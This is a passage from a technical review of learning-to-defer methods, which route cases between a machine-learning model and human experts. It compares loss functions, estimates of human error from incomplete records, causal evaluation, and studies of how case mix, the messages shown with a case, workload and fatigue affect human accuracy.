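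Suppose the person got a case right, and the network gives "defer" a share of 0.98 and the right answer 0.01. The 2020 loss is about 4.6, nearly all of it a penalty for not learning an answer the model will never have to give. The new loss is 0.02. If a perfect pair of model and deferral rule exists, minimising the new loss finds one, provided the network can represent it. Training can get stuck at a poorer solution, though it reached zero training error in tests on data where a perfect pair existed. The paper that introduced the new loss leaves open whether it is consistent.

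They also tested artificial data for which no perfect pair existed. The lowest possible error was 7.5%. With 1,000 training cases, the exact program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method 21.4%.

### How much learned rules gain over a confidence threshold

Mozannar and colleagues also ran one of the broadest comparisons of these methods. The table shows the whole system's accuracy with a plain confidence threshold and with their new loss, which they combined with an ordinary classification loss for these tests.

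| Data | Person | Confidence threshold | New loss | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, perfect pair exists | simulated | 88.2% | 97.9% | +9.7 |
| Artificial, no perfect pair | simulated | 79.7% | 87.9% | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, person knows 5 of 10 classes | simulated | 74.7% | 79.5% | +4.8 |
| Reoffending by defendants | real | 67.8% | 67.0% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with crowdworkers' labels | real | 96.6% | 96.9% | +0.3 |
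| Hate speech | real | 92.6% | 92.4% | −0.2 |
| Photographs, noise level 80 | real | 91.0% | 91.2% | +0.2 |
| Photographs, noise level 95 | real | 87.5% | 86.5% | −1.0 |
| Photographs, noise level 110 | real | 80.9% | 80.2% | −0.7 |
| Photographs, noise level 125 | real | 75.6% | 75.5% | −0.1 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | real | 97.2% | 97.6% | +0.4 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | real | 89.9% | 91.3% | +1.4 |

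The learned rule gained 5 to 10 percentage points with simulated people. With recorded answers from real people, it did better in four tests and worse in five, and the average difference was almost zero. The simulated people were far more accurate on some kinds of case than on others, which a learned rule can exploit. Real annotators probably struggled with many of the same pictures as the model.

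The tests with real people are also small. About a fifth of the roughly 1,200 noisy photographs were used for testing, so each test picture is worth 0.4 percentage points. The methods also deferred different numbers of cases, so the table doesn't compare them at equal human workload. The table can't rule out a modest benefit from learned rules, but it gives no reason to expect one on ordinary data.

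Mozannar and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest learned method, which trains a predictor of the person's mistakes and compares its output with the model's confidence. They write that this method often outperforms the plain threshold, but on their real data it did worse than the threshold in six of nine tests. Okati's method did worse in eight, though it is designed for data with several human answers per case and here it had only one.

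*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, from 2026, adds a deferral rule to a finished model. It makes two weighted copies of the past cases. One copy gives more weight to cases the model did well on, and the other gives more weight to cases the expert did well on. A small network then learns to tell the copies apart, and the system defers the cases that look most typical of the expert's copy. A case with loss *ℓ* gets a weight of *e*<sup>−*ℓ*/*γ*</sup>. With *γ* = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, a loss of 0 gives a weight of 1 and a loss of 1 gives a weight of 0.14. If the model and the expert were both right, the case has the same weight in both copies and doesn't help the network tell them apart. Changing the deferral rate only requires moving the threshold for deferring.

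The tests used CIFAR-100 and MedMNIST, a set of small medical images. All the experts were simulated, usually by a larger network. In some tests the training data had wrong labels or few examples of most classes, and in others the expert had seen few examples outside its specialty. The baselines were a plain confidence threshold, an earlier two-stage loss and two estimators that compare the deciders. All the methods performed about equally well on clean data, but on the altered data the new method consistently beat the confidence threshold, which did extremely badly on skin images with a specialist expert. The paper plots accuracy against deferral rate, so the methods can be compared at equal workload.

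One simple comparison estimator assigns each past case +1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the expert was right and 0 otherwise, then trains a network to predict this number. The average of these numbers over similar cases is the error gap with its sign reversed. This estimator beat the new method in two of the altered settings but failed badly in another, on tissue images with a specialist expert, possibly because it overfitted.

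### Routing among several experts

If several experts could take a case and can be ordered from cheapest to most expensive, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest training a separate deferral score for each step. The case moves along the sequence until it reaches an expert whose score indicates that it should stay there. Mozannar and Sontag's loss can cover several people at once by adding an output and a term for each person.

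Adding experts can make a trained rule worse, even though an ideal rule could ignore the new ones and do no worse. If ten analysts all judged a past purchase correctly, the extended loss has ten terms that reward deferral and one that rewards learning the answer. A network of limited capacity may then use most of that capacity to predict whether the analysts will be right, and its own answers can become less accurate.

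Errors in estimating people's accuracy can also make a system defer when it shouldn't, and the risk grows with the number of people it can choose from. Suppose a model is right about 92% of a certain kind of purchase and every analyst is right about 90%, so the model should decide these purchases itself. The designer estimates each analyst's accuracy from 100 past decisions. With one analyst, there is about a 21% chance that the estimate comes out above 92% and the system wrongly defers. With ten analysts, there is about a 90% chance that at least one estimate is above 92%. The system then sends the purchases to the analyst whose estimate is highest by luck, which adds the cost of a review and makes the decisions less accurate.

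Pooling the records helps if the analysts are about equally good. The ten analysts have made 1,000 decisions in total, so the standard error of their combined accuracy is about 1 percentage point, instead of 3 for each analyst. A designer could start with one estimate for the whole team and give an analyst a separate one only when the records show a clear difference on some kind of case.

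## Estimating human error from incomplete records

To train a deferral rule, a designer would ideally have a person's answer and the true outcome for every past case. Research datasets often come close, because researchers can pay people to label every picture. Few organisations can do the same. In the fraud example from Leitão and colleagues, analysts review about 5% of purchases and have no time for the thousands of others that a model learns from. If all five analysts in a team reviewed every deferred purchase, so that the rule could learn about each analyst, the team could review only a fifth as many purchases.

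Analysts also review only the purchases the model was least sure about, so the records don't show how they would do on the purchases it kept. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes this as bandit feedback, in which only the chosen decider's loss becomes known. A deferral system has slightly more information, because it can usually run the model on deferred cases too. But it can't find out what an analyst would have answered on cases the model kept, so, as Leitão and colleagues point out, a team can't simply retrain a rule on the records it produced.

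Mozannar and Sontag suggested training a model on the reviewed cases to predict the person's answers, then using it to fill in the missing ones. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the reviewed and unreviewed cases differ, as they do whenever cases are deferred based on confidence.

A random audit avoids the problem. If analysts can review 200 purchases a day, they can use 10 of those reviews for purchases picked at random from those the model kept. This takes 5% of the team's time and gives 200 answers in 20 working days. If the error rate is about 10%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes random deferral as impractical or unethical. In an audit, though, the model's decision can stand while the analyst answers separately, so no customer is affected.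 The main drawback is that 200 answers give one average for all kept purchases and little information about any particular kind.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

The true outcome is often missing as well. A defendant can be rearrested while on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a borrower can default only if a lender grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

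Suppose a loan officer grants 60 of 100 applications and 6 of the borrowers default. The officer made 6 mistakes among the loans granted and between 0 and 40 among the refusals, depending on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. The officer's error rate is therefore between 6% and 46%.

A deferral rule needs only the difference between the model's errors and the officer's, so some of the missing outcomes don't matter. When both would refuse an applicant, they are both right or both wrong, and the difference stays the same. Suppose the model would refuse 5 of the officer's 60 borrowers, 3 of whom defaulted, and would lend to 15 of the 40 people the officer refused. Only the missing outcomes for those 15 matter. If none of them would have repaid, the officer makes 14 fewer mistakes than the model. If all of them would have repaid, the model makes 16 fewer. They make the same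 number of mistakes if 7 would have repaid, but we can't tell from the records whether the real number is higher or lower.

Leitão and colleagues mention that decision-makers can be compared without the missing outcomes, using how many cases each one refuses and how many of the accepted ones go wrong. If two officers each refuse 40% of similar applicants, the one with fewer defaults has made fewer mistakes overall, whatever the refused applicants would have done. This is harder with a model, because nobody knows whether the applicants it would have accepted but the officers refused would have defaulted.

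### When the record omits what the doctor saw

Human error can be hard to estimate even when every reviewed case has an outcome. For example, 200 patients might have identical records, but half have signs of the illness that anyone in the room can see. The doctor errs on 5% of them. The other half show no signs, and the doctor errs on 35% of them. The doctor's error rate over all 200 is 20%.

Suppose a nurse has been choosing which of these patients the doctor sees. The table shows what a designer would conclude from the records of 100 of them, for two nurses and two models.

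| Patients the nurse sent | Doctor's recorded error | Doctor's error if all are deferred | Model's error | What a rule based on the records does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with signs, 20 without | 11% | 20% | 15% | defers, although the model is better |
| 20 with signs, 80 without | 29% | 20% | 25% | keeps, although the doctor is better |

Either way, the wrong choice causes 5 extra errors per 100 patients. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the estimate would settle at 11% or 29%, not 20%. The visible signs are a hidden confounder, meaning something missing from the data that affects both who decides a case (or which treatment a patient gets) and the outcome.

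### Deferral rules that allow for hidden information

Several recent papers deal with hidden confounding in systems that choose treatments. Each patient's record shows the result of the treatment they received but not of the alternative. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, the drug will appear to work better than it does.

Designers usually assume a limit on how much the hidden information could have influenced the doctors. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with the same record got a drug. Based on the record alone, each patient's odds of getting the drug were 60 to 40. The designer assumes that the true odds, given everything the doctor saw, differ from this by at most some factor. With a factor of 1.5, a patient's chance of getting the drug lies between 50% and 69%. With a factor of 3, it lies between 33% and 82%.

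The same factor limits how differently the untreated patients could have responded to the drug. In the treated group, 30% didn't recover. With a factor of 1.5, between 20% and 45% of the 40 untreated patients would not have recovered on the drug, so 22 to 32 of them would have. Adding the 42 treated patients who recovered gives 64 to 74 recoveries if everyone had taken the drug. The other ranges follow in the same way.

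| Assumed factor | Recovery if all get the drug | Recovery if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 70% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 64–74% | 40–60% |
| 3 | 51–78% | 30–70% |

With a factor of 1.5, the drug is better even in the worst case, so the system can recommend it. The ranges overlap if the factor is 3, and the records aren't enough to determine which option is better.

*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a deferral rule from such ranges. The system learns to defer with higher probability when the ranges overlap more, and to divide the remaining probability among the treatments according to the ranges' positions and widths. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) builds the limit on hidden influence into the training of the deferral policy, and adds a version that accounts for differences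 in expertise between decision-makers. *When to Act and When to Ask* uses a similar limit to calculate the cost of each possible action, then trains a rule on those costs with an extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

These results depend on the assumed factor, which nobody can estimate from the records because it concerns what they omit. A designer has to ask the doctors what they look at, or try several factors and see where the recommendation changes. Overlapping ranges also don't show that the doctor would choose better than the system. If doctors used unrecorded signs of illness, they can probably use them again on the next patient. But the unrecorded influence might equally have been a shortage of beds, which wouldn't be evidence of their skill. Li's team tested their method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so their results don't show how well it would work on hospital records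 with an unknown confounder.

### Learning about a new expert from twenty answers

A deferral rule trained on one group of experts can fail when a new expert joins. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) try to adapt the rule to each expert using a few of that expert's past answers.

The method starts with a network trained on pictures whose correct labels are all known. A second network takes a small set of an expert's past decisions, each consisting of a picture, the correct label and the expert's label, and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes the expert. A third network uses this list to predict whether the expert would label a new picture correctly. When its confidence is at least 95%, training treats the prediction as a real record and teaches the network to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted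 copy of the picture.

The system then generates the missing answers, using the correct label where it predicts that the expert would be right and a random wrong label elsewhere. It trains a deferral rule on these answers, and the rule's deferral score depends on the expert's description. When a new expert supplies a few labelled examples, the rule adjusts without retraining.

In the smallest test on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the system had 20 answers from each of ten experts. Ramgolam and colleagues report that as the number of examples grew, accuracy quickly approached that of a rule trained on every expert's complete answers. However, their experts were simulated and unusually easy to learn about. Each one knew eight of the ten classes perfectly and was wrong about every picture in the other two, so a single answer from a class was enough to show whether the expert knew it. A real annotator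 who is right about 80% of pictures in every class is much harder to assess. With 20 answers, the estimate of that person's overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and two answers per class would show almost nothing about individual classes. The method reduces the amount of human judgement required, but it still needs the correct label for every picture, so it does not address selective labels.

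### Agreement among experts as a signal

When outcomes are missing or measure the wrong thing, agreement among experts can partly replace them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies hotlines for reporting child abuse and neglect in the United States, where a call worker decides whether a social worker should visit the home. Existing models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the family. That outcome misses at-risk children whom other kinds of help could protect, and it is known only for families who were investigated.

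Statisticians can often correct for selective labels by giving more weight to the few cases of a given kind that have a recorded outcome. This fails if call workers never send anyone out for a particular kind of call, because there are no outcomes to reweight. But the workers agree on these calls, and De-Arteaga and colleagues use that agreement as information.

The records contain only one worker's decision per call, so agreement between workers has to be inferred. If workers ordered a visit after 97 of 100 similar calls, they may agree, or one person on the night shift may have taken 90 of those calls and ordered visits out of habit. The researchers therefore train a model to predict the workers' decisions and look for calls where it gives one decision a very high probability. They then use influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if certain training records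 were given more or less weight. They infer that workers agree only if the prediction depends on the decisions of many workers rather than one or two.

The method trains the final model on the workers' decisions where it infers that they agree, and on the recorded outcomes elsewhere. The paper also proposes versions that use the inferred agreement when a new call comes in, including one that defers to people. The hotline data included calls that workers consistently treated as high-risk although the child was not later removed, and the method significantly improved precision on these calls.

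Workers can agree because they share a prejudice. The researchers suggest checking whether the inferred consensus treats demographic groups differently, but acknowledge that this can't prove the consensus right or wrong. Consensus labels also create a problem for a deferral rule. If the workers' shared decision counts as the truth, their error on those decisions is zero by definition, so the error gap can never show the model to be more accurate. Consensus labels can therefore be used to train the model, but not to measure the workers' accuracy.

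### Testing whether people add information

Before collecting more records, an organisation can test whether its experts have any information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) examines whether experts add value that no algorithm could get from the available features. If they don't, the organisation might automate the task or at least limit how often people can override the model.

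The basic idea is to compare cases that look the same to the model. If two patients have identical scans and a doctor can tell which one is ill, the doctor must be using other information. Identical scans hardly ever occur, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart. A group *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* in the class,

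$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X),\,Y \mid X \in S\big)\big| \le \alpha$$

where *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small number. Within the group, no algorithm's prediction then has more than a weak linear relationship with the truth. If the expert's answers do vary with the truth there, they contain information that the algorithms have missed. The method fits a simple regression of the outcome on the expert's answer in each group, which automatically ignores the expert where the answers are uninformative.

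Alur and colleagues tried this with eight leading algorithms for reading chest X-rays, using 500 scans. The majority view of five radiologists counted as the truth, and three others served as the experts. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good at detecting a collapsed lung. But on 148 scans (29.6%), all eight algorithms answered "collapsed", and the radiologists correctly cleared some of them. The paper gives the radiologists' results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

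| Decider | Collapses missed, of 106 | False alarms, of 42 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 34 | 41 |

The paper concludes that the radiologists did better than every algorithm on these scans. This is true when performance is measured, as in the paper, by the correlation between answers and truth, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. But deferring all 148 scans to the first or third radiologist would prevent one error, and deferring them to the second would add nine. If missing a collapse is worse than a false alarm, deferring to any of the three would do harm.

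The radiologists' answers are still informative. About 72% of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, but only 49% of those the first radiologist cleared had one. A system could use this to adjust its risk estimate without handing over the decision. The test therefore shows where human judgement is useful, but the designer still needs the error gap to decide whether to defer. The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray, and they might add more in a clinic, where they could also examine the patient. But using other radiologists' majority view as the truth may have favoured them.

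A second experiment used photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm using 33 features of each photograph was 72.2% accurate at predicting which groups had succeeded, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human participants. The participants' guesses still helped to predict success among photographs that the algorithm scored alike.

### Measuring what a deployed rule achieves

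Once a rule is in use, comparing accuracy on deferred and kept cases can make people look worse than the model because they get the harder cases. Suppose the model is right about 95% of the purchases it keeps and analysts are right about 80% of those it defers. If the model would have been right about only 60% of the deferred purchases, each deferral still raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 points.

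Palomba and colleagues treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask how the same case would have turned out without it. If the owner can run the model on deferred cases, the effect of deferral is simple to calculate. The owner scores each deferred case 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Most papers instead report how much the whole system's accuracy exceeds the model's, which is this average multiplied by the deferral rate. The owner needs the effect per deferred case to judge whether the rule chooses the right cases.

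The researchers applied this to seven deferral methods and reported only the most accurate one for each dataset, so the results probably look slightly better than they should. On CIFAR-10 pictures labelled by people, deferral raised accuracy by 1.9 points per deferred case when people decided every case and by 26.5 points when they decided about 10%. Multiplying by the deferral rate gives a total gain of roughly 2.7 points when people decided a tenth of the cases, compared with 1.9 when they decided all of them. Results for hate speech were similar (1.9 and 29.5 points per deferred case). On pictures of galaxies, where the model was better than the annotators, deferring more than 30% of cases lowered accuracy.

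The same calculation can show whether deferral helps some groups more than others. On chest X-rays, the effect reached 26.2 points for men but was smaller and not statistically significant for women. The data don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones, because the test set had only about 880 scans and a non-significant result for women doesn't rule out a real benefit.

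### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Often either a person or the model can decide a case, but not both. A hospital that hands some patients over to a model no longer knows what its doctors would have decided about them. Palomba and colleagues address this with regression discontinuity, which economists and education researchers use to study rules with a sharp cut-off, such as a minimum exam score for a scholarship.

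Suppose a system defers every case with a deferral score of 0.60 or more. Cases scoring 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike, but the model decides one and a person decides the other. If decisions are 78% accurate just below the threshold and 85% accurate just above it, the jump of 7 points is due to the change of decider. With *K* for the score, *κ* for the threshold and *T* equal to 1 when the final decision is right, the effect is

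$$\tau_{RD} = \lim_{k \downarrow \kappa}\mathbb{E}[T \mid K=k] \;-\; \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa}\mathbb{E}[T \mid K=k]$$

In practice, a program fits a line to the results on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

The jump estimates the average error gap for cases at the threshold, so it shows which way to move the threshold. If reviews are free, the system should defer more cases when the jump is positive and fewer when it is negative. If reviews are limited, a positive jump is normal and estimates how many errors one more review would prevent. In a test on artificial data, the jump was −36 points when the model kept 20% of cases and +49 points when it kept 60%. It turned positive between 40% and 50%, the same range in which the system's accuracy peaked, although the estimates at 40% and 50% were not statistically significant.

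The method needs many cases near the threshold. The artificial test set had 10,000 cases, and the real test sets had about 880 to 5,000. Most of the estimates on real data were not statistically significant. The estimates also apply only at the threshold, so they can't show whether people help on the cases with the highest scores. The method also requires a true outcome for every case, which a lender doesn't have for the applicants it refused.

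The comparison is valid only if the model's and the person's accuracy would each change smoothly across the threshold. Nobody can verify this directly, but Palomba and colleagues recommend checks that can expose a violation. One is to look for jumps at false thresholds, where the decider doesn't change. Another is to look for unusually many cases just on one side of the real threshold, as might happen if fraudsters had learned to stay below it. The galaxy data failed both checks because most scores were bunched around a single value. Accuracy can also jump at the threshold if people try harder on cases they know the model has passed to them.

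## How the choice of cases and the workload change human accuracy

Ranking cases by error gap works only if a person's error on a case stays the same whatever else the system defers. Otherwise, introducing a deferral rule can make people more or less accurate than they were when the designer measured them. People may judge a case differently depending on which other cases they receive, what the system tells them about the case, and how many cases they have already decided.

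### Rare classes in the deferred set

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined whether deferral rules send people an uneven mix of cases. It tested a plain confidence threshold, a rule that compares the model's confidence with predicted human error, and the joint loss introduced by Mozannar and colleagues in 2023.

In one of the datasets, only 3.2% of the chest X-rays used for training showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred about 10% of X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung, depending on the method. A model trained on few examples of a class often has low confidence in its predictions for that class.

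In this dataset, deferring so many of the rare cases probably made the deferred set more balanced than the full set of scans. Suppose 320 of 10,000 scans (3.2%) show a collapsed lung. If a system defers 1,000 scans, including 46% of those 320, then 147 of the deferred scans, or about 15%, show a collapsed lung.

The researchers got much more lopsided deferred sets when they removed training examples of one class from three other datasets and left the test cases unchanged. On galaxy images, that class's share of the deferred set rose from 53% to 91% with the confidence threshold, from 51% to 90% with the joint loss, and from 46% to 67% with the comparison rule. On a set of tweets, the share rose from about half to 90% or more with all three methods. Deferred sets this uneven are therefore most likely when a class was rare in the training data but is common among the cases the system now receives.

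### Sorting galaxies in balanced and lopsided sets

Pesenti and colleagues then tested how an uneven mix affects people. Participants recruited through Prolific sorted 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The researchers told them that an AI model had chosen to involve a person in these cases. One group saw 75 images of each kind, a second saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth images, and a third saw the reverse.

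The images for every group came from the same two pools of 135, so a typical smooth image was about equally hard in all three. The researchers had removed unclear images and those on which the original annotators often disagreed. Participants got no feedback on their answers. The researchers excluded 74 of the 300 recruits for switching away from the browser tab more than once, which left 226.

The table shows how often participants were right. The figures marked "about" follow from the averages that the paper reports.

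| Images shown | Smooth images right | Non-smooth images right | All images right | Share of answers that were "smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% | about 47% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% | about 57% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% | about 40% |

Participants were least accurate on whichever kind of image made up most of their set. The differences between groups on the same kind of image were statistically significant, except for the one between 72% and 79% on smooth images, which became significant only when the researchers included all the participants they had excluded.

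### The main effect and the interaction

The researchers analysed the answers with a regression that included the group, the kind of image and their interaction. The main effect of group was not significant (p = 0.735), but the interaction was (p < 0.001).

The main effect weights smooth and non-smooth images equally, even if a group saw only 15 of one kind. With this weighting, accuracy was about 75% in the balanced group, 74% in the mostly smooth group and 72% in the mostly non-smooth group, so there was little difference to detect. The interaction tests whether the effect of the mix depends on the kind of image, and it clearly did. A mostly smooth set lowered accuracy on smooth images and raised it on non-smooth ones.

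These results suggest that an uneven mix of images moved mistakes from the rare kind to the common kind without making people much worse at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy was still about 10 percentage points lower in the uneven groups, because nine out of ten images were of the kind on which participants' accuracy had fallen. In a regression that ignored the kind of image, the effect of group was significant (p = 0.007). The 10-point drop is what matters for a deferral rule, because a system's total error counts every case once.

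### Why people made more mistakes on the common kind

This is the opposite of what we would expect from research on visual search. People searching for something, such as a weapon in luggage or a cancer on a mammogram, tend to miss it more often when it appears in 10% of cases or fewer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Pesenti and colleagues instead suggest a test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "A" several times in a row on a multiple-choice test may start to doubt themselves, because they expect the right answers to look random. Participants who kept seeing smooth galaxies may likewise have called some of them non-smooth because they expected a more even mix. The shares of "smooth" answers in the table fit this account, since people gave that answer only about 57% of the time even when 90% of the images were smooth. The instructions may have encouraged this expectation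 by showing six examples of each kind.

To explore this idea, the researchers looked at images where a participant switched from one answer to the other. In the uneven groups, each extra identical answer in a row before a switch lowered the odds that the switch was right, by about 8% in the mostly smooth group and 5% in the mostly non-smooth group. The balanced group showed no such decline. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and its result inconclusive.

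The decline in accuracy after longer runs could also occur if people judged every image independently. In the mostly smooth group, answers of "smooth" were right about 98% of the time and answers of "non-smooth" only about 20%, because so few images were non-smooth. Long runs were more often runs of "smooth", the more common answer, so the switch that ended them was more often to "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. Comparing only switches in the same direction would avoid this problem.

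The experiment provides stronger evidence that the mix of cases matters than of why it matters. The direction of the effect may also differ for professionals. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans knows that most are normal, and may be more likely to miss a rare cancer than to doubt a long run of normal scans.

### What an uneven mix does to the error gap

Suppose a model misclassifies 33% of smooth galaxies. In records from a balanced set, people misclassify 28% of them, so the rule defers smooth galaxies to people. If smooth galaxies then make up 90% of the deferred set, people misclassify 38% of them, which is worse than the model. Retraining the rule on these new records will stop it from deferring smooth galaxies. That may even out the mix and raise human accuracy, and the rule will then start deferring them again after the next round of training.

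Pesenti and colleagues propose, but did not test, telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven or building the effect of the mix into the deferral rule. A designer could also balance the mix by giving reviewers extra cases of the rarer kind, which the model would normally keep, and still using the model's answers for those cases. In the galaxy study, balancing a set of 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth images would take 120 extra non-smooth ones. Going by the accuracies in the table, people would make about 14 fewer mistakes on the smooth images and one more on the original non-smooth ones, so roughly every 10 extra reviews would prevent one mistake. The extra reviews would be better used for further deferrals if those deferrals had error gaps above 0.10.

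According to Pesenti and colleagues, a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues found that people felt more capable and more satisfied when working on cases a model had deferred than on randomly chosen ones. Pesenti's team takes this as a sign that delegation can improve the performance of the person and the model together, although people can feel more capable without being more accurate.

### What people are told about a deferred case

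In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied how the message that comes with a deferred case affects accuracy. The task was to identify which photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. About seven in ten such photographs are empty, often because heat or wind set off the camera.

The model was correct on 97.2% of a test set, and individual volunteers on 96.1%. The deferral rule sent people the photographs whose model score fell within a middle range, about 1% of the total. The model was correct on only 57.7% of these.

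The researchers showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people on Prolific. With each photograph, participants saw no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of these four conditions.

| Message | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
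| Both | about 59% |

People were more accurate when told that the model had deferred, and less accurate when shown its prediction. Both effects were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues think being told about the deferral led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, but they didn't record how long people spent on each photograph.

Participants also did better than the model, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit of deferral because the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model would be right on about half of them. Across all the photographs the rule deferred, the model's accuracy was nearly eight percentage points higher than on those 80.

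Showing people the model's prediction did harm because it influenced them more when it was wrong. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Without seeing the prediction, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change a larger share of their answers. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure of their own answer.

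Based on these two figures, showing people the model's prediction should help if the model is right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. The model was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs. At that rate, showing the prediction would lower human accuracy by about 0.7 points, less than half the loss in the experiment.

The effect on the whole system is small when few cases go to people. This rule defers about 100 of 10,000 photographs, and telling people that the model deferred would lead to three or four more right answers. The same change in human accuracy would matter much more in a system that defers most of its cases, such as the Dutch screening scheme.

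Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in other tasks. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but their responses to the other messages differed from those of the Prolific participants. In other tasks too, a designer should probably measure human error with the same message that people will see in use, because records of people working unaided can give the wrong error gap even when they cover the right cases.

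### Limits for each person and unequal costs

DeCCaF, the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assigns all the cases in a batch at once, keeping each analyst within their own workload limit.

Suppose two fraud analysts can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first case correctly and a 90% chance on the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If Ana takes the first case and Ben takes the second, the expected number of correct judgments is 1.55. If they swap cases, it is 1.80. It may therefore be better to give a case to the less accurate analyst when the more accurate one would make a bigger difference on another case.

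DeCCaF estimates these chances with a single model of the whole team, which takes the analyst's identity as an input. It needs only one analyst's answer for each past case. A solver then searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of right answers within the limits. A manager can change the limits every day, for example when an analyst is ill, without retraining the models.

The method also gives more weight in training to past cases where a mistake would cost more. In the main setting, missing a fraudulent bank-account application cost as much as wrongly rejecting about 18 honest ones. Unequal costs change which cases are worth deferring, because an analyst who makes fewer mistakes overall may still make more of the expensive ones.

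The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications with teams of nine simulated analysts. In the main cost setting, at the lower of two alert rates, mistakes under DeCCaF cost the equivalent of 3.4 missed frauds per 100 flagged applications, compared with 3.6 under an earlier method, 4.0 under random assignment and 4.6 when the model decided every case. DeCCaF was clearly better than the earlier method in five of six settings. In the other, it did no better than random assignment.

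The researchers conclude that modelling the team jointly has benefits. But the earlier method also assigned cases differently, sending each one to the highest-scoring analyst who still had room, so some or all of DeCCaF's improvement could have come from planning the batch as a whole. The tests also fixed the model's share at about a tenth of the flagged cases, so they mostly measured how well DeCCaF chose among analysts, not how well it decided whether to involve one.

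If the system sends its hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that person's recorded accuracy will fall, which can make a good analyst look bad. The researchers suggest giving every analyst some randomly selected cases from time to time, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new data for retraining.

These simulations limited how many cases an analyst could review, but the chance of a mistake depended on the application and the model's score, not on how many cases the analyst had already reviewed. An analyst was therefore as likely to misjudge a given application at the end of the day as at the start.

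### Fatigue during a session

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let a person's accuracy change with the number of cases already decided. Their method, FALCON, uses a curve in which accuracy first rises as the person warms up and then falls as they tire. With *ρ* for the number of cases the person has decided and *L* for the length of the session, accuracy is

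$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho\le\hat\rho L\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{if } \rho>\hat\rho L\end{cases}$$

Accuracy starts at *w*<sub>0</sub>, peaks at *w*<sub>peak</sub> and eventually falls towards *w*<sub>base</sub>. The other parameters set when accuracy peaks, when the decline is half complete, and how steep it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first 10 images the person decides. It then falls to 85% by the 75th image and stays close to 70% from about the 120th.

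Each deferral affects later ones, so the system can't treat cases separately. Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes a state and takes an action that earns a reward and affects the next state, while keeping some total within limits. Here the state is the current case and the person's workload so far. Deferring adds one to the workload, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the number of deferred cases must stay within a set range.

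In terms of the error gap, the best rule defers a case when

$$w(\rho)-p_m(x) \;>\; \tau + V(\rho)-V(\rho+1)$$

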